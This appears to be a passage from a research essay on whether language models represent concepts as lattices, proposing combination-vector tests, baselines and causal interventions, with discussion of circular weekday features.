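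A basic test is to fit "pet" using rabbits, hamsters and other pets that don't eat meat, and "carnivore" using wolves, lions and other wild animals. Animals that are both, such as cats and dogs, are held out and then checked to see whether they fall in both half-spaces. If 90% of them fall in the "pet" half-space, 85% fall in the "carnivore" half-space, and the errors are independent, about 77% should fall in both. A much lower figure would be a problem for both the lattice and the ordinary linear account, because the attributes would not combine.

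To tell the accounts apart, we can compare the average vectors of four groups. Suppose they are (0, 0, 0) for animals that are neither pets nor carnivores, (1, 0, 0) for those that are only pets and (0, 1, 0) for those that are only carnivores. If the two attributes simply add up, carnivorous pets should average (1, 1, 0). If their average is (1, 1, 0.5), the extra (0, 0, 0.5) belongs to the combination. In general, this extra vector is

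(both) − (pet only) − (carnivore only) + (neither).

Random variation means the extra vector will never be exactly zero. One can split each group in half, calculate the vector once from each set of halves, and take the inner product of the two results. If the true vector is zero, these inner products average zero over many repetitions with new animals. A clearly positive average would favour the view that the model represents the meet as a unit. An average near zero would favour the linear account, although the half-spaces would still overlap in the right place.

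The test needs many pairs of categories, with groups matched for how common their words are. Cats and dogs appear far more often in text than most animals, and this difference in frequency could also produce an extra vector.

Xiong's ranking test did not isolate such pairs, and the study of meets between autoencoder units did not examine whether hidden states contain anything beyond the sum of the two attributes.

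### Changing the attribute list

If the hierarchy comes from the model, it shouldn't depend much on who wrote the list of attributes. Exact inclusion is sensitive to the list, because one object falls under another only if it has all of the other's attributes. Adding an attribute can break a relation but never create one. If each attribute independently has a 2% chance of breaking a true is-a relation, 36% of true relations remain with 50 attributes and 13% with 100. A graded inclusion score is therefore more suitable.

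One could divide Xiong's 100 animal attributes into two random halves, use the hidden states to infer is-a relations among the same held-out animals from each half, and measure how well the two sets of relations agree. GPT-4o's table of labels needs the same test as a baseline, because its two halves may already agree. If the relations from the hidden states agree no better than those from the table, the hierarchy could come entirely from the labels. Better agreement would suggest that the hidden states add information about the hierarchy. That would support a hierarchy in the vectors, but it would not show that the model uses it.

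Another useful check is to change the prompt. Xiong appears to have prompted the models with names alone, while *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) treats probe directions as dependent on the prompt. If a new prompt changed the directions but not the order of concepts, the order would be the more stable description of the model. Xiong used one list per domain and reports no test of either kind.

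### Four baselines

Xiong's random and mean baselines don't show how much of the result comes from the labels, the names or the statistics of text. Four more baselines would show this if each went through the whole procedure, from fitting directions to scoring meets.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What an equally good score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| shuffled labels | the table and its lattice | the method produces the result by itself |
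| untrained model | which tokens are in each name | shared words such as "dog" explain the result |
| static word vectors | which words occur near each other | word statistics are enough |
| matched random vectors | the mean and covariance of the hidden states | the overall shape of the data explains the result |

Labels should be shuffled by swapping whole rows of the table between objects, which preserves every rule among the attributes. Shuffling each column separately would destroy them and make the baseline too easy to beat. The untrained model should have the same architecture and tokeniser as the trained one.

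Such baselines have already changed how researchers interpret the right angles between concept vectors, as in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. Nava and Wyart found the same hierarchical pattern in word2vec as in Gemma, and they conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but doesn't exist for that reason. Their work covers trees, so nobody has yet shown whether static word vectors do as well as Llama on meets and joins.

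If they did, that wouldn't refute the lattice hypothesis, but it would make it a claim more about word statistics than about large language models. If Llama did much better, word co-occurrence would not be enough to explain the result. Separate attributes might still explain it, because a larger model may represent them more accurately.

### Does the model use the meet?

All these tests examine vectors without changing them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, show how to test whether a model uses a structure. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The hidden states for the day names form a circle, in the order of the week.

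The researchers fitted a linear map from the five directions of greatest variation to this circle. They then replaced Monday's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state did, so the position on the circle was enough to determine which day the models counted from.

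The same study shows that a structure can exist without being useful for a task. GPT-2 also has a circle of weekdays, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, compared with 31 for Mistral and 29 for Llama. A lattice found in hidden states could likewise contribute nothing to the model's answers.

A similar experiment for meets needs a question whose answer depends on a combination of properties. For example, researchers could tell the model that only carnivorous pets need a licence, and ask whether a rabbit needs one. They could then move the hidden state for "rabbit" across the boundary for "carnivore" without changing its other projections, and do the same with the hidden state for "wolf" and the boundary for "pet".

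Correct answers alone would not reveal a meet. The next table gives invented log-odds for "yes" under two mechanisms.

| | neither | pet only | carnivore only | both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the model adds up separate attributes | −6 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| the model responds to the combination | −4 | −4 | −4 | 4 |

Both mechanisms give the correct answer in all four cases, since the log-odds are positive only when both attributes are present. In the first row, each attribute adds 4 to the log-odds whether or not the other is present. In the second, neither attribute changes the log-odds unless the other is present. These changes are therefore more informative than the final answers, though later layers could distort them.

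A second intervention would test whether the model uses a representation of the meet. It would set the hidden state's component along the extra vector for carnivorous pets, taken from the comparison of four groups, to its average while keeping the projections on "pet" and "carnivore" unchanged. If the model then answers questions about licences incorrectly but still identifies a cat as a pet and a carnivore, it uses a representation of the meet. If nothing changes, the separate attributes are probably enough, or the model has another copy of the information.

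How a vector is found can affect the result. On Mistral, Engels and colleagues fitted one circle to labelled prompts at layer 8 and found another with a sparse autoencoder. The labelled circle worked slightly better at layer 8 but had almost no effect at layer 6, where the autoencoder's circle still worked well. A meet that appears with both methods would be more convincing.

Xiong reports no interventions, and Sakata and colleagues' interventions changed only a concept's parent. No published experiment appears to test whether a model uses a meet.

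### Features that need more than one direction

The circle of weekdays is also difficult for both accounts to explain, because it isn't a set of separate yes-or-no attributes. Engels and colleagues call a feature with several dimensions reducible if a rotation and a shift can divide it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or never active together, as with breeds of dog. The circle doesn't seem to divide in either way.

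Cover's formula counts the ways a half-space can split the days. For seven points in a plane, a linear boundary can make 2 × (1 + 6 + 15) = 44 of the 128 possible splits. On a circle, these are the 42 ways to pick out a run of consecutive days, plus the two splits that put all seven days on the same side. "Weekend" therefore has an attribute direction in the plane of the circle, but "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" does not. A probe on the full hidden state could still find a direction for those three days, since seven points in thousands of dimensions can be split in any way, but that direction would need a component outside the plane that the model uses for counting days.

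One can derive a lattice from a table of weekdays, but it would omit the circular structure that the interventions showed to be important. The model's task is to find the day two days after Monday, and that relation has nothing to do with inclusion. "Comes before" isn't even a partial order on a circle, because following it from Monday leads back to Monday.

Quantities that vary along a line are easier to include in a lattice. An analyst can set thresholds for weight, such as 1 kg and 10 kg, and everything over 10 kg is also over 1 kg. Hong et al. (2026), in *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, found low-dimensional subspaces whose geometry reflects a numerical quantity that a model has to infer from examples. Thresholds could describe such a quantity if it lies along a line, but the analyst would have to choose where to put them.

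Xiong names cyclic and continuously varying concepts as a limitation, and nobody knows how common they are. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable circles, but they can't tell whether such features are rare or their search missed them. They also consider the circles linear in a broader sense, because each lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. For attributes such as "has feathers", a single direction may still be a good approximation.

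### The lattice as a description

Even if every test favoured separate attributes, the lattice might still be worth computing as an aid to interpreting the embeddings. *Interpreting the neural code with Formal Concept Analysis* (Endres, 2008) used concept lattices in this way for recordings from a high-level visual area of the brain. The lattice displayed how the neural responses to many stimuli were related, which doesn't require the brain to compute meets or joins.

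Xiong proposes similar uses for language models. His scores could help people check whether a model's vectors behave logically in any domain with a table of objects and attributes, such as types of verbs. He also suggests adding the scores to the training objective, which would penalise a model for breaking rules. That would build some of the structure into the model, as with boxes and order embeddings, so finding it afterwards would not support the hypothesis about existing models.

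A lattice used as a description has to be accurate on held-out objects, but it doesn't require evidence that the model uses meets. Its rules can help find specific errors. If the table derived from a model marks an animal as feathered but not egg-laying, either a direction gives an incorrect reading of the hidden state or the model is wrong about the animal. Asking the model whether the animal has feathers and lays eggs would help determine which.
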